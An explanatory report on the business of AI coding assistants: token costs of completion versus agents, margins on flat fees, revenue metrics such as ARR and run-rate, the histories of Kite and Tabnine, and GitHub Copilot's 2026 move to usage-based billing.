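# The economics of AI coding assistants: revenue, market size and whether code completion is a proven market

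## What coding assistants sell and how revenue is counted

AI coding assistants are programs that write or change software. The simplest finish a line of code while a programmer types it. The most advanced take a written task, such as repairing a failing test, and work on it for minutes or hours with little supervision. All current assistants run on large language models, which produce text one token (a few characters) at a time. Model makers charge by the token, so every suggestion or answer costs the seller money.

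Three questions about this business are easily confused: whether people pay for help with coding, whether they pay for code completion itself or for a package that includes it, and whether the sellers make a profit. A yes to one does not settle the others, because a tool can attract many users who never pay, and a firm can multiply its sales every year while losing money on each customer.

### Completion, chat and agents

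Code completion suggests the next few characters or lines while a programmer types. The suggestion usually appears in grey at the cursor, and the programmer accepts it with one keystroke or dismisses it by continuing to type. Some editors also predict where the programmer's next change will be and propose that change. GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, calls this feature "next edit suggestions" in its Copilot assistant.

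Programmers don't request code completions, so a completion has to appear before they finish typing the line themselves. *SLA-Awareness for AI-assisted coding* (2025) classifies completion as a task with short input and short output, where a wait of several seconds is unacceptable. *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) describes how JetBrains, a maker of code editors, built a model to meet that constraint. JetBrains wanted to answer 90% of requests within 500 milliseconds, so it chose a small model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The model reads at most 8,192 tokens of surrounding code, and JetBrains trained it to fill gaps of no more than 700 characters.

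*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports that users of JetBrains' cloud completion see only about a third of the suggestions that still fit the code when the model has finished, and accept about 30% of the ones they see. Roughly one usable suggestion in ten is therefore accepted. The seller also pays to compute the other nine, which it can afford only because each costs so little.

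Chat puts a conversation window beside the code. The user asks why a function fails or how to call a library, reads the reply and decides what to do with it.

A coding agent takes a task, reads files, writes code, runs it and corrects it over many steps. GitHub sells agents in several forms. In the editor's agent mode, the tool picks the files to change and offers edits and terminal commands for the user to approve. The cloud agent works on a separate branch of the code and can open a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before merging it. Copilot bundles completion, chat and agents, so a subscription alone doesn't show that the buyer wanted completion.

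### Why an agent uses so many more tokens

An agent calls a language model repeatedly, and the model usually keeps nothing from one call to the next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model the user's task, instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to print a file's contents. If it returns a tool call, the program runs it, appends the result to everything it sent before, and sends it all again. The cycle ends when the model's output contains no tool call.

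Because each call resends the history, total input grows faster than the number of calls. If the first call carries 20,000 tokens and each later call carries 1,000 more than the last, ten calls send 245,000 tokens in all and forty calls send 1.58 million, more than six times as many. Prompt caching removes much of this cost. The provider keeps its work on the unchanged part of the prompt and charges about a tenth of the usual input price to reuse it. Computation then grows in line with the number of steps, as Bolin points out. The charge for re-reading is small per token, but it applies at every step to a longer history.

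*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions of real work by 43 developers who used Codex and Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic. Each task that a user typed in led to an average of 8.8 model calls. The median call re-read about 119,000 tokens of history, read 875 new tokens and wrote 214. It therefore read more than fourteen times the maximum input of JetBrains' completion model, and its output was about as long as a paragraph.

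At the model makers' list prices, the average request cost $1.01. The median was only $0.33, because a few very long requests pull the average up. Re-reading history made up 59.5% of total spending despite the discount, while the text the models wrote made up 11.2%. These figures come from researchers recording their own use, and an ordinary company's developers may well use agents more lightly.

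In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 500 real software problems, four times each, with eight different models. The agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as a conversation about code, but the conversations came from a separate collection of problems, so part of that gap reflects bigger jobs. Variation between runs is a bigger problem for setting prices, because runs on the same task differed by up to 30 times in tokens. The more expensive runs were not reliably better, since accuracy levelled off at intermediate cost. When the models estimated their own token use in advance, the best correlation with actual use was 0.39, and the estimates were consistently too low.

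### The margin on a flat fee

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. For a coding assistant, that is mostly the cost of running models, whereas serving one more user of ordinary software costs very little. Uniqus' *Built on Borrowed Intelligence*, a consultancy's guide to accounting for AI products, puts the gross margins of AI products at 25–60%, compared with the 80–90% that software investors expect.

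Many assistants charge by the seat, a licence for one named user at a fixed monthly price. The margin on one such user is

margin = (price − requests × cost per request) ÷ price

where a request is one completion or one task for an agent. Take two invented users who each pay $20 a month. The first triggers 3,000 completions at $0.001 each. They cost the seller $3, which leaves a margin of 85%, as good as ordinary software. The second gives an agent 600 tasks at $0.05 each. They cost $30, and the margin is minus 50%.

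If both users are on the same plan, the seller takes in $40 and spends $33, a margin of 17.5%. The plan would lose money overall if more than about 63% of subscribers were like the second user. The seller breaks even on a single user at 20,000 completions or 400 agent tasks a month. Typing speed limits how many completions one person can trigger, but it doesn't limit agent tasks, since a user can run several agents at once and leave them working.

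Five cents a task is also a generous assumption. At the median cost that Zhu and colleagues found, a $20 subscription covers about 60 tasks a month, and at the average cost about 20. Their figures are list prices, though, and a company that runs its own models presumably pays less than one that buys access to another company's.

The alternative is usage-based billing, in which the seller charges for model use instead of, or on top of, a price per seat. Bai and colleagues argue that subscriptions suit chat products because a typical user consumes a bounded and predictable number of tokens, and that this assumption fails for agents. They expect charging by consumption to remain the most practical option until someone can forecast the cost of a task. Usage-based billing shifts uncertainty about cost from the seller to the buyer, who cannot see the bill beforehand and also pays for failed runs.

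### Recognised revenue, ARR and run-rate

Recognised revenue is what a firm has earned in a period under accounting rules. The firm books it as it delivers the service, regardless of when the customer pays. OnlyCFO's finance newsletter explainer *Dangers of ARR vs GAAP Revenue* gives the example of a six-month, $120,000 contract, for which the seller recognises about $20,000 a month.

Annual recurring revenue, or ARR, is the yearly value of the subscriptions in force. It became software investors' favourite measure when firms sold annual contracts by the seat and could count on most customers to renew. Intel Capital's *Your AI Revenue is Not Recurrent* defines ARR strictly, as contracted, predictable revenue only. This excludes one-time fees and overages, which are charges for use beyond a plan's allowance.

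Run-rate revenue, also called annualised revenue, is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, or a recent quarter's multiplied by four, on the assumption that revenue will continue at the same rate. The six-month contract above, at $20,000 a month, has a run-rate of $240,000, twice what the customer has agreed to pay.

Usage-based sales need a separate formula because they don't come from subscriptions. Willison (2026) quotes one that Reuters Breakingviews attributed to Anthropic, in which run-rate revenue is the last 28 days of usage sales times 13, plus monthly subscription income times 12. A firm with $2 million of usage sales in 28 days and $1 million a month in subscriptions would report a run-rate of $38 million, but its ARR in the strict sense would be at most $12 million.

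ARR can stand for either annual recurring revenue or annual run rate, and no formal accounting standard governs the term. *Make ARR Useful Again*, advice to founders from the startup programme a16z speedrun, warns that a vague "ARR" can mislead investors unintentionally. According to OnlyCFO's *The "ARR" Guide for an AI World*, by 2026 the term in practice meant run-rate revenue. Six venture capitalists told Garfinkle (2025), in *Founders are using creative accounting to boost lofty ‘ARR’*, that startups were counting pilots, one-time deals and contracts not yet in use as recurring revenue. One investor described a founder whose "ARR" turned out to be a two-week trial. When a young company announces an ARR figure without defining it, it is safer to assume the figure is run-rate revenue.

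Even an honest run-rate sits far above recognised revenue when a firm is growing fast. Imagine a firm whose run-rate grows smoothly, at a constant percentage rate, from $100 million on 1 January to $1.2 billion on 31 December. After a fraction *t* of the year the run-rate is 100 × 12^*t* million dollars. Recognised revenue is the area under that curve, which comes to

(1,200 − 100) ÷ ln 12 = 1,100 ÷ 2.485 ≈ 443

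or about $440 million. The firm can announce that it has reached $1.2 billion and file accounts that show little more than a third of it, and both numbers are correct. Slower growth narrows the gap. Had the run-rate only doubled, from $600 million to $1.2 billion, the firm would have recognised about $866 million.

Recognised revenue is what customers have paid for so far, and profit is calculated from it. Run-rate is the better guide to the coming year, provided that customers stay and keep using the product as much as they did in the month on which the figure is based.

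### Sales through a cloud reseller

Companies often buy access to a model through a large cloud provider they already use, and the provider keeps a share of the price. The model maker can count the sale in two ways. If a customer pays $100, gross booking means the model maker records $100 of revenue and treats the provider's share as an expense. Under net booking, it records only the part it keeps.

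Under US accounting rules, a company books the full price of a service if it is the principal in the sale, meaning that it controls the service before the customer receives it. If it only arranges the sale, it is an agent (a go-between, not a coding agent) and books only its commission. Deloitte's *Accounting Considerations Related to SaaS Resellers' Arrangements* describes a customer who pays a reseller $2 million for a year of another firm's online software. The reseller keeps $400,000 and passes on the rest. Although it sets the price and sends the invoice, it cannot direct the software or keep it running, so it is an agent and its revenue is $400,000.

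Deloitte's second case is closer to a coding assistant built on another company's model. A security firm builds a supplier's service into its own product and is responsible to customers for the whole product. The customers do not know that the supplier exists. The firm is the principal, so it records everything its customers pay as revenue and the supplier's fee as a cost.

The choice affects both revenue and gross margin. In the hypothetical sale below, the customer pays $100, the cloud provider keeps $20, and the models cost $40 to run.

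| | Gross booking | Net booking |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cost of running the models | $40 | $40 |
| Gross margin | 60% | 50% |
| Provider's share, as a selling expense | $20 | – |
| Left over | $40 | $40 |

The seller ends up with the same amount of money in both columns, but the first shows higher revenue and a higher gross margin. The margin is higher only if the provider's share counts as a selling expense, which is how Anthropic treats it, according to The Decoder. If the share counted as a direct cost of service, the gross margin under gross booking would fall to 40%.

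Anthropic books its cloud sales gross, and OpenAI books some of its cloud sales net. Neither method is necessarily wrong. Accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios that two companies with the same business model can come to different conclusions (*Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026). *Anthropic, First Read* (Collins, 2026) reports that the filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing in October 2026 keeps the gross method.

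Adding up the revenue of several firms can also count the same spending twice. If a developer pays $20 for an assistant and the seller pays $10 of that to a model maker, the two firms together report $30 of revenue from $20 of spending.

### Retention and churn

Churn is the share of customers or revenue that a firm loses in a period. Monthly losses compound, so a firm that loses 5% of its customers every month has lost 46% of the original group after a year. Fast growth hides this because new buyers more than replace the ones who leave, and the run-rate keeps rising. Runway, which sells finance software, therefore advises reading any run-rate alongside churn or net revenue retention.

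Net revenue retention is what last year's customers pay now as a percentage of what they paid then. Suppose ten companies each paid $100 last year. Two have since left, and the other eight have bought more seats and now pay $150 each. The group's total spending has risen from $1,000 to $1,200, so net revenue retention is 120% despite the two departures. When it is above 100%, revenue grows even without new customers.

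On a metered plan, a coding assistant's revenue retention rises whenever customers use more tokens, and developers use far more when they move from completion to an agent. Retention can therefore rise sharply in a year when the customer's programmers get no more done.

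## Kite: many users, almost no buyers

Adam Smith founded Kite in San Francisco in 2014. The company made a code completion tool, at first only for Python, and gave it away for most of the company's life. It stopped working on the tool in 2021. In a farewell post on 16 November 2022, Kite reported that 500,000 developers had used the tool every month, that it had spent almost nothing on marketing, and that these developers would not pay for the tool.

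The post also mentions $100 million, which was Smith's estimate of what it might cost to build a tool that writes code reliably, not what Kite spent. He added that nobody had tried yet. Kite had far less money. In January 2019 the press reported a $17 million funding round, but according to SiliconANGLE's *AI programming startup Kite raises $10M to make developers more productive* (2019), only $10 million of that was new money. The other $7 million was earlier funding that converted into shares. One of the investors was Nat Friedman, then chief executive of GitHub, which released a preview of Copilot two years later.

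Smith said Kite failed because the models were too weak for the tool he had in mind and because individual developers do not pay for tools.

### What Kite charged

In Smith's account, Kite hired engineers, built the product, found users, and only then looked for revenue. Its early pricing doesn't quite fit that order, since VentureBeat listed one paid plan for individuals and another for businesses when the tool launched publicly in March 2017.

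| Date | Users, by Kite's count | Paid versions |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | 60,000 sign-ups for the private test | Pro: $79 a year for individuals, $189 for businesses |
| January 2019 | 30,000 | None |
| May 2020 | 250,000 a month | Pro: $19.90 a month |
| February 2021 | 400,000 | Pro, and Team Server at $40 per user a month |

The 2017 plan probably brought in very little, since VentureBeat called the new Pro plan Kite's first paid product in 2020. The early tool also sent users' code to Kite's servers, and many developers objected. The January 2019 version addressed that objection by running on the user's own computer. VentureBeat reported that this also cut the wait for a suggestion from 50–200 milliseconds or more to 5–20 milliseconds. Kite dropped its paid versions at the same time, and its user count grew about eightfold over the next sixteen months, while the product was free.

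Because Kite's model ran on the customer's processor, a free user cost the company almost nothing, and growth never forced it to find revenue. Later completion companies that paid for their own computing had less time to do so. Codeium, one of them, mentioned costs when it announced its first paid tier for individuals.

Kite Pro charged for whole-line completions, which had previously been free, and for longer ones. It was free for students and for anyone who wrote only JavaScript, so only professional Python programmers had a reason to pay. DevClass' *Kite AI coding pulled down to earth* points out that even they could get most of the functions in the free version.

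### Weak models

Kite's tool predicted very little code at a time. Smith judged his models by how many tokens ahead they could predict accurately. He told TechTarget, for *Kite launches enterprise-grade code completion tool*, that the free and Pro versions predicted two on average. Team Server, which employers ran on their own machines, predicted three, or four once it had trained on the employer's code. A token of code is often just a name or a bracket, so a good suggestion saved a few keystrokes.

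Kite's models were tiny. VentureBeat reported 4 million parameters for the one on the user's computer and 100 million for Team Server, while JetBrains' Mellum, a small model by recent standards, has 4 billion. In 2019, when Smith moved the tool off the cloud, he told VentureBeat that local machines might limit how sophisticated its models could become.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives some idea of how far Kite was from Copilot, though it tested Kite's rival Tabnine rather than Kite itself. The paper introduced OpenAI's Codex model, a descendant of which first powered Copilot. OpenAI later reused the name for its coding agent. The paper's HumanEval test asks a model to write 164 short Python functions from descriptions, and each function must pass a set of automatic checks. Tabnine's largest free model solved 2.6% of the problems at the first attempt, while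 Codex, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8%. With a hundred attempts at each problem, the figures were 7.6% and 72.3%.

OpenAI also tested much smaller versions of Codex. A version with 12 million parameters solved 2.0% of the problems at the first attempt, and one with 85 million solved 8.2%. If Kite's models did about as well as Codex models of the same size, the desktop model would have solved 2% at most and the server model 8% or 9%.

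Kite never offered to write whole functions, so a low score wouldn't mean its completions were useless. Half a million people kept the tool installed and working. The gap matters more for what a seller could charge for. Copilot could often turn a comment into a working function, which Tabnine's model almost never did on this test. Smith writes that engineering managers pay only for distinct new capabilities, and this was one. His two reasons are therefore linked, because a weak model can offer only a modest gain in speed, which managers declined to buy.

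Smith also concluded that Kite had been more than ten years too early, which, counting from its founding, would mean the market was not ready until 2024 or later. GitHub was already charging for Copilot when he wrote this.

### The wrong buyer

Kite (2021) advertised that its users wrote code 18% faster. For a hypothetical developer who costs an employer $150,000 a year and spends a quarter of the working week writing code, that would save about 15% of coding time, worth some $5,700 a year, while Team Server cost $480. But the figure was Kite's own, and even a manager who believed it could see no reason to buy, because saving a few minutes a day doesn't reduce payroll.

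Kite barely tried to sell to employers, so it is hard to tell how unwilling they were to buy. During its private test in 2016 and 2017, Kite received dozens of enquiries from Fortune 500 companies that wanted to run the tool on their own servers. It announced such a version in 2017, cancelled it in 2019 and launched Team Server in February 2021. According to DevClass, the tool was unavailable by June of that year, so employers had perhaps four months to buy Team Server.

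Later sellers earned a great deal from employers. Copilot accounted for more than 40% of GitHub's revenue growth as it went from autocomplete to a product for company teams, according to Sequoia Capital's *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke on Building Copilot*. Employers remained Codeium's main source of revenue even after it began charging individuals. Sacra's *Cursor* estimates that the code editor Cursor gets about 60% of its revenue from large corporate buyers. These sales support Smith's view of who pays, but they don't show that Kite's product would have sold, because the later products do much more than completion.

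The claim that individuals don't pay is weaker. DevClass quotes a web developer on the forum Hacker News who loved JetBrains' IntelliJ editor, which an employer paid for, but would have used Microsoft's free VS Code if the money had been their own. That attitude is common because platform companies such as Microsoft give developer tools away to draw people to their platforms. But Sacra estimates that about 40% of Cursor's revenue comes from smaller customers, presumably including individuals. Kite's experience shows only that in 2020 and 2021 very few people would pay $20 a month for slightly longer Python completions when a free version did most of the job.

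### Tabnine, which did sell completion

Jacob Jackson, an undergraduate at the University of Waterloo, began writing TabNine in early 2018 and put it on sale that autumn. It indexed the user's code and suggested completions as they typed, in any programming language. *TabNine's first month in review* (Jackson, 2018) reports more than 2,000 downloads in the first 48 hours.

Jackson's pricing experiments are more instructive than anything Kite published. A licence first cost $29. Jackson reasoned that people who didn't much like the tool wouldn't buy it even for $1, while people who used it whenever they wrote code would pay more than $29. He raised the price to $99, but made the features free and charged only to remove a mildly annoying message. Nobody bought it. He went back to charging for the features, at $49, and people bought it, though weekly revenue fell after the launch.

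In 2019 Jackson added a neural network, Deep TabNine, which used OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 and was trained on 2 million files from GitHub, according to *Programmer's Helper*. It lists licence prices of $49 for individuals and $99 for businesses. Jackson then sold TabNine to Codota, an Israeli company that Dror Weiss and Eran Yahav had founded in 2013. Calcalist's *Tricentis acquires Israeli AI startup Tabnine* dates the purchase to 2019, while TechTarget dates it to March 2020. Codota took the Tabnine name and later sold a Pro plan at $12 a month after a free trial, well below Kite's price.

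Investors liked Tabnine more than they had liked Kite. Weiss (2023) announced a $25 million round led by Telstra Ventures, with Atlassian as a new investor, and Calcalist puts the total raised at $55 million. Latka's *How Tabnine hit $5.8M revenue with a 48 person team in 2022* is a third-party source, so its revenue figure deserves little weight. About 40,000 people paying for a year of the $12-a-month plan would produce $5.8 million. That would be about 4% of the more than one million developers Popolizio reports in *How Tabnine Automates 30-50% of Coding for 1M+ Developers*. The real share of individual subscribers was presumably lower, since businesses were also paying.

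Tabnine shifted its focus away from completion and towards large employers. It developed what it calls an Enterprise Context Engine, a constantly updated map of a customer's code, documents and systems that AI agents can consult. Pulse 2.0's *Tabnine* reports that the company has hundreds of enterprise customers. But in February 2025 it laid off 15 of its 80 employees, though it told Calcalist that its enterprise business had grown significantly the year before.

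On 30 July 2026 Tricentis, a software-testing company, bought it. Neither side disclosed the price, but Calcalist reports an estimate of tens of millions of dollars, so investors may have got back less than they put in. Tricentis wanted the context engine for its testing agents. Its announcement (Tricentis, 2026) lists six capabilities that it gains from the deal, none of them code completion. Existing customers keep their support, but new customers can't sign up, according to DevTools Review's *Claude Code vs Tabnine (2026)* (2026).

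Selling to employers kept Tabnine going for five years after Kite stopped, but did not make it a large company. By the end, code completion was no longer the reason to buy it.

### What the evidence cannot separate

Copilot differed from Kite in almost every way, so comparing the two is a poor way to isolate why Copilot sold better. GitHub (2022) began selling Copilot to individuals in June at $10 a month, half the price of Kite Pro, and they subscribed. Copilot also had a far stronger model and came from the site where many programmers already kept their code. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap in sales.

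Copilot could not have taken Kite's paying customers, because Kite's tool had been unavailable for about a year before Copilot went on sale.

Supermaven, a completion tool that Jackson launched in 2024 after selling TabNine, is a better test of quality because it did not have GitHub's backing. EMEA Tribune's *AI coding assistant Supermaven raises cash from OpenAI and Perplexity co-founders* reports over 35,000 users, paid plans at $10 a month per user and ARR of $1 million, which implies roughly 8,300 paying users, or nearly one in four. Kite had fourteen times as many users but, by Smith's account, its product failed to generate revenue.

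So some individuals will pay a small company for completion and little else, if the completion is good. Models improved between 2020 and 2024, but Copilot also spent two of those years getting programmers used to the idea that such a tool costs $10 a month. The two effects can't be separated, because nobody sold a tool as good as Copilot in 2019 or one as weak as Kite's in 2024. It is also impossible to know whether employers would have bought Team Server if Kite had launched it in 2017, when their enquiries were recent.

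### Free users as evidence of a market

A free tool's user count combines the two groups Jackson described, people who would miss the tool and people who simply haven't removed it. Kite's 500,000 users showed strong demand in one sense, since people chose the tool without advertising and kept using it. But they provided almost no market proof, meaning evidence that buyers already pay for a product of this kind. If 1% of them had bought Pro at the discounted annual rate of $16.60 a month, Kite would have collected just under $1 million a year, barely enough to pay its roughly 15 employees.

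Smith might have learned this sooner by charging a small share of his users early and seeing how many stayed. Jackson had a partial answer within a month, from a much smaller audience.

Kite's lack of buyers was poor evidence that code completion had no market, since GitHub was selling it about a year after Kite's tool disappeared. Kite had no proof of a market and was betting on what its product could be worth once models improved. The models did improve, but by then Smith's team was too tired to pursue even its new idea, a code search tool.

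## GitHub Copilot: from a flat fee to metered use

GitHub opened a free preview of Copilot in June 2021, around the time Kite's tool became unavailable. Copilot suggested whole lines and functions inside the editor, and GitHub began charging individuals $10 a month for it in June 2022. GitHub added a Business plan at $19 per user at the end of that year and an Enterprise plan at $39 in early 2024. It kept all three prices when it changed its billing in June 2026. Subscribers got little more than code completion in 2022, but by 2026 they also got chat and several kinds of agent.

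### The reported loss of 2023

In October 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that Copilot had lost an average of more than $20 a month per user in the first months of that year, and that some users cost as much as $80 a month. The report relied on one unnamed person who knew the figures, and Microsoft publishes no Copilot accounts that would confirm or refute them.

If the figures are right, the average $10 subscriber cost about $30 a month to serve, a margin of minus 200%. That casts doubt on the idea that completion is cheap, because Copilot did little else at the time. Each completion probably cost GitHub several times more than a tenth of a cent, since running a model was far more expensive in early 2023 than it is now. At a tenth of a cent each, a user would have had to trigger 30,000 completions a month, or about 1,400 every working day, to cost $30. The average may also have included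 costs other than running models.

Microsoft could easily afford the loss. Copilot had about a million paying users by October 2023, and losing $20 a month on each would have cost $240 million a year, while Microsoft's annual revenue was more than $200 billion. A startup with the same costs would have had to raise its price or limit use. The report covers a few months of 2023, so it doesn't show Copilot's margins today.

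### Users, subscribers and organisations

Microsoft reveals Copilot's size only on its quarterly investor calls, and it has not always used the same measure. Microsoft (2023) gave the number of paid users and organisations, while Microsoft (2025) and, in July 2026, Microsoft (2026) gave the number of users of any kind.

| Call | Users, free and paid | Paid subscribers | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
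| October 2023 | – | over 1 million | over 37,000 |
| January 2024 | – | 1.3 million | over 50,000 |
| April 2024 | – | 1.8 million | – |
| July 2024 | – | – | over 77,000 |
| April 2025 | 15 million | – | – |
| July 2025 | 20 million | – | – |
| October 2025 | over 26 million | – | – |
| January 2026 | – | 4.7 million | – |
| April 2026 | – | – | nearly 140,000 |
| July 2026 | 50 million | – | – |
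| October 2026 | – | – | – |

The user count is the weakest of the three measures. When the count was 20 million, GitHub told TechCrunch that it meant all-time users, including people who had tried Copilot once and left. The count also includes users of the free plan that GitHub introduced in December 2024. It nearly doubled between October 2025 and July 2026, even though GitHub accepted no new individual subscribers for about two of those months, so much of the growth must have come from people who paid nothing.

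The 4.7 million paid subscribers were 75% more than a year earlier, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Q2 2026* (2026), which implies about 2.7 million in January 2025. Paid subscriptions had roughly doubled in the year before that, so their growth was slowing while growth in total users sped up. Jacobs, in *Satya Nadella argues that Microsoft's AI bet is paying off*, compares the 4.7 million with the 20 million users of mid-2025, which would mean that nearly one user in four paid. Using the later count of 26 million users, the share is 18%. A similar share of Supermaven's users paid, but Copilot had hundreds of times more users.

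Microsoft said in April 2026 that nearly 140,000 organisations used GitHub Copilot. Even if all 4.7 million subscribers worked for these organisations, the average would be about 34 seats each. Some large companies have bought thousands, so most of these customers must be small teams.

### How much revenue

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, came closest to giving a revenue figure in July 2024, when he told investors that Copilot was already a larger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. Press reports at the time of the purchase put GitHub's revenue at $200 million to $300 million a year. Nadella's statement is consistent with the April 2024 count of 1.8 million subscribers, who would pay a total of $216 million a year at $10 a month each, or $410 million at $19. Copilot was therefore a real business two years after launch, which Kite never became,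 but Nadella was comparing it with the much smaller GitHub of 2018.

Microsoft has published no revenue figure for Copilot since then. Its *FY27 Q1* results, issued in October 2026, report growth for Azure and Microsoft 365 but have no line for Copilot. The table uses list prices to set rough limits on annual revenue, multiplying the 4.7 million subscribers of January 2026 by each monthly price and by twelve.

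| If every subscriber paid | Revenue per year |
|---|---|
| $10 (Pro) | $0.56 billion |
| $19 (Business) | $1.07 billion |
| $39 (Enterprise, or Pro+ for individuals) | $2.2 billion |

The actual figure is somewhere in this range, because Copilot sells all of these plans. With a hypothetical mix of 40% of subscribers on Pro, 45% on Business and 15% on a $39 plan, the average would be $18.40 and the total about $1.04 billion. Microsoft's remarks suggest that the actual mix was shifting towards the more expensive plans. The number of Enterprise customers rose 55% in one quarter of 2024, according to Microsoft (2024), and Neowin reports that Pro+ subscriptions grew 77% in the last quarter of 2025.

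Discounts would lower the estimate. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft's Q3 FY26 Take-Aways*, reports that many customers get 20–40% off Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's assistant for office work. GitHub Copilot is a different product, but the same sales staff often negotiate with the same buyers. A 30% discount for everyone would cut the middle figure from $1.07 billion to $0.75 billion. Extra usage would raise the figure, because even before June 2026 customers could pay for more than their plan allowed.

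These are also run-rates. If subscriptions grew smoothly from 2.7 million to 4.7 million during 2025, they averaged about 3.6 million over the year and, at $19 a month each, would have produced about $820 million of recognised revenue. In April 2026 Microsoft put the run-rate of its whole AI business at more than $37 billion, so Copilot subscriptions made up only 1.5% to 6% of it.

### Why the flat fee stopped working

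GitHub first tried to ration its expensive features by counting requests. From mid-2025, a Pro subscriber got 300 "premium requests" a month and could buy more at four cents each. Each typed instruction counted as one request, or as several if it went to one of the most powerful models, regardless of how long the job took. GitHub (2026) acknowledged that a quick question and a coding session lasting several hours could cost the user the same amount, and said it had absorbed much of the difference in running costs.

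On 20 April 2026 GitHub (2026) stopped accepting new sign-ups for its Pro, Pro+ and student plans but kept the free plan open. It also tightened the limits on existing subscribers, setting those for Pro+ at more than five times those for Pro. Companies could no longer buy the Business plan online. Two days later Willison (2026) noted in *Changes to GitHub Copilot Individual plans* that the $10 Pro plan had lost access to Claude Opus 4.7, then one of Anthropic's strongest models, and that GitHub had dropped the earlier Opus models altogether.

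Software companies rarely turn away paying customers. GitHub explained that long agent sessions, often several at once, now regularly used far more computing than it had designed the plans to cover. It evidently expected new subscribers on the old terms to be a burden, though that doesn't prove that Copilot as a whole was losing money, and part of the problem may have been a shortage of machines.

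A week later, on 27 April, GitHub announced that every plan would move to usage-based billing on 1 June. Foley reports that Nadella said on the April call that any Microsoft product sold per user, including coding, "will become a per-user and usage business".

### What GitHub meters

Since 1 June, GitHub has charged for input, output and cached tokens. Each plan includes a monthly allowance of "AI Credits", valued in dollars, and every use of chat or an agent draws on that allowance at the published price of the model used.

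The effect on an agent task is easiest to see with numbers. Take a task that needs nine model calls, each of which re-reads 120,000 cached tokens, reads 1,000 new ones and writes 200. This is close to the typical task that Zhu and colleagues recorded. Assume that a million tokens cost $0.30 if cached, $3 if new and $15 if written:

- cached input: 1,080,000 tokens, $0.324
- new input: 9,000 tokens, $0.027
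- output: 1,800 tokens, $0.027

The task costs about 38 cents, so the $10 allowance on a Pro plan pays for 26 such tasks a month. Under the old rules, the same task used one premium request, or a few with a stronger model, and the plan covered up to 300 tasks a month. The subscription still costs $10, but the effective price of a task has risen about elevenfold.

Every Copilot plan includes unmetered code completions and next edit suggestions, so a programmer who wants only completion still pays the 2022 price. Such a subscriber is probably very profitable now, because GitHub collects $10 a month and the subscriber uses no credits. That is a reversal if Copilot really lost $20 a month per completion user in early 2023. GitHub's decision suggests either that completion now costs too little to be worth charging for separately or that GitHub doubts people would pay for it by the token, though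 the company has not said which.

| Plan | Price per month | Included credits | June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Pro+ | $39 | $39 | $39 |
| Business | $19 per user | $19 per user | $30 per user |
| Enterprise | $39 per user | $39 per user | $70 per user |

Subscribers who used up the old allowance could switch to a cheaper model. GitHub removed that option, so chat and agents now stop when the credits run out unless the customer has set a budget for additional spending. GitHub may cap that budget for individuals according to their payment history (GitHub, 2026). It also launched Copilot Max, a plan with a larger allowance for heavy users. Annual subscribers kept their premium requests until their year ended, but GitHub raised the number of requests that each model used.

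Employers got more flexible terms, because GitHub pools their credits. A company with 100 Business seats has $1,900 in credits a month to share. If 90 of its programmers use $5 each, the other ten can use $145 each before the company pays anything extra. When the pool runs out, an administrator decides whether to buy more credits at published rates or cut people off. Administrators can also limit what any one person uses. For automated code review, in which an agent comments on a proposed change, GitHub charges employers credits for the tokens and also bills them for the time on GitHub Actions, its service for running automated jobs (GitHub, 2026).

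### How customers reacted

GitHub had offered customers a preview of their new bills from early May, but many were still unprepared. Ars Technica's *AI costs how much?* (2026) describes users who posted their own statistics on the day of the change, showing that a few hours of what had been their normal work used a large part of their monthly credits. Some reported spending a month's allowance in less than a day. Tom's Hardware's *Github Copilot customers report up to 100-fold price hikes* collected similar complaints from GitHub's own forum and from social media.

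Under the flat fee, a Pro subscriber who used all 300 premium requests paid about three cents for each, so a task that used $3.33 of tokens became a hundred times more expensive under metered billing. An agent that works for an hour can easily use that much. But the complaints came mainly from people who had been getting the most out of the flat fee, so they are weak evidence about the typical subscriber, who may not have noticed the change.

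Neither GitHub nor Microsoft has published a churn figure, so it is hard to tell how many customers left. Microsoft said in July that Business and Enterprise seats had continued to grow, but did not mention individual subscriptions. GitHub had kept individual plans closed to new subscribers into June, so new sales could not replace cancelled subscriptions. GitHub's *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026), dated 17 June, announced that the company would admit new subscribers gradually over the following weeks. It also offered existing customers who were running out of credits an upgrade to the next plan for the difference in price.

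### Was the growth price or use?

Microsoft told investors in July that Copilot revenue had "accelerated over 60% quarter-over-quarter". Taken at face value, this means that Copilot earned over 60% more in April to June than in January to March. The increase is more remarkable because the new billing applied only in June.

Suppose Copilot earned $100 a month in the first quarter of the year and $480 in total in the second. If April and May still produced $100 each, June produced $280, nearly three times as much as a normal month. Some of the increase came from new seats. Subscriptions had been growing by 75% a year, or 15% a quarter, but even allowing for that growth, June's revenue was a little more than twice what subscriptions alone would have produced.

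In the middle case, revenue from April to June would be equivalent to about $1.7 billion a year, and June revenue alone to $3 billion a year. The June figure is a maximum because revenue probably rose in April and May too, after the tighter limits of 20 April gave Pro subscribers a reason to move to a plan that cost almost four times as much.

Most of June's jump must have come from the change in pricing. The plans cost the same as before, but agents' work that the flat fee had covered now used up credits, and customers paid for the excess. Use was also growing quickly. In October Nadella said that the number of pull requests written by agents on GitHub had risen sixfold in six months, which is about 35% a month. If Copilot use grew at the same pace, it could account for perhaps a third of the increase in monthly revenue, which more than doubled. Copilot use may have grown more slowly, since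 customers who had just learned how much their use cost had good reason to cut back.

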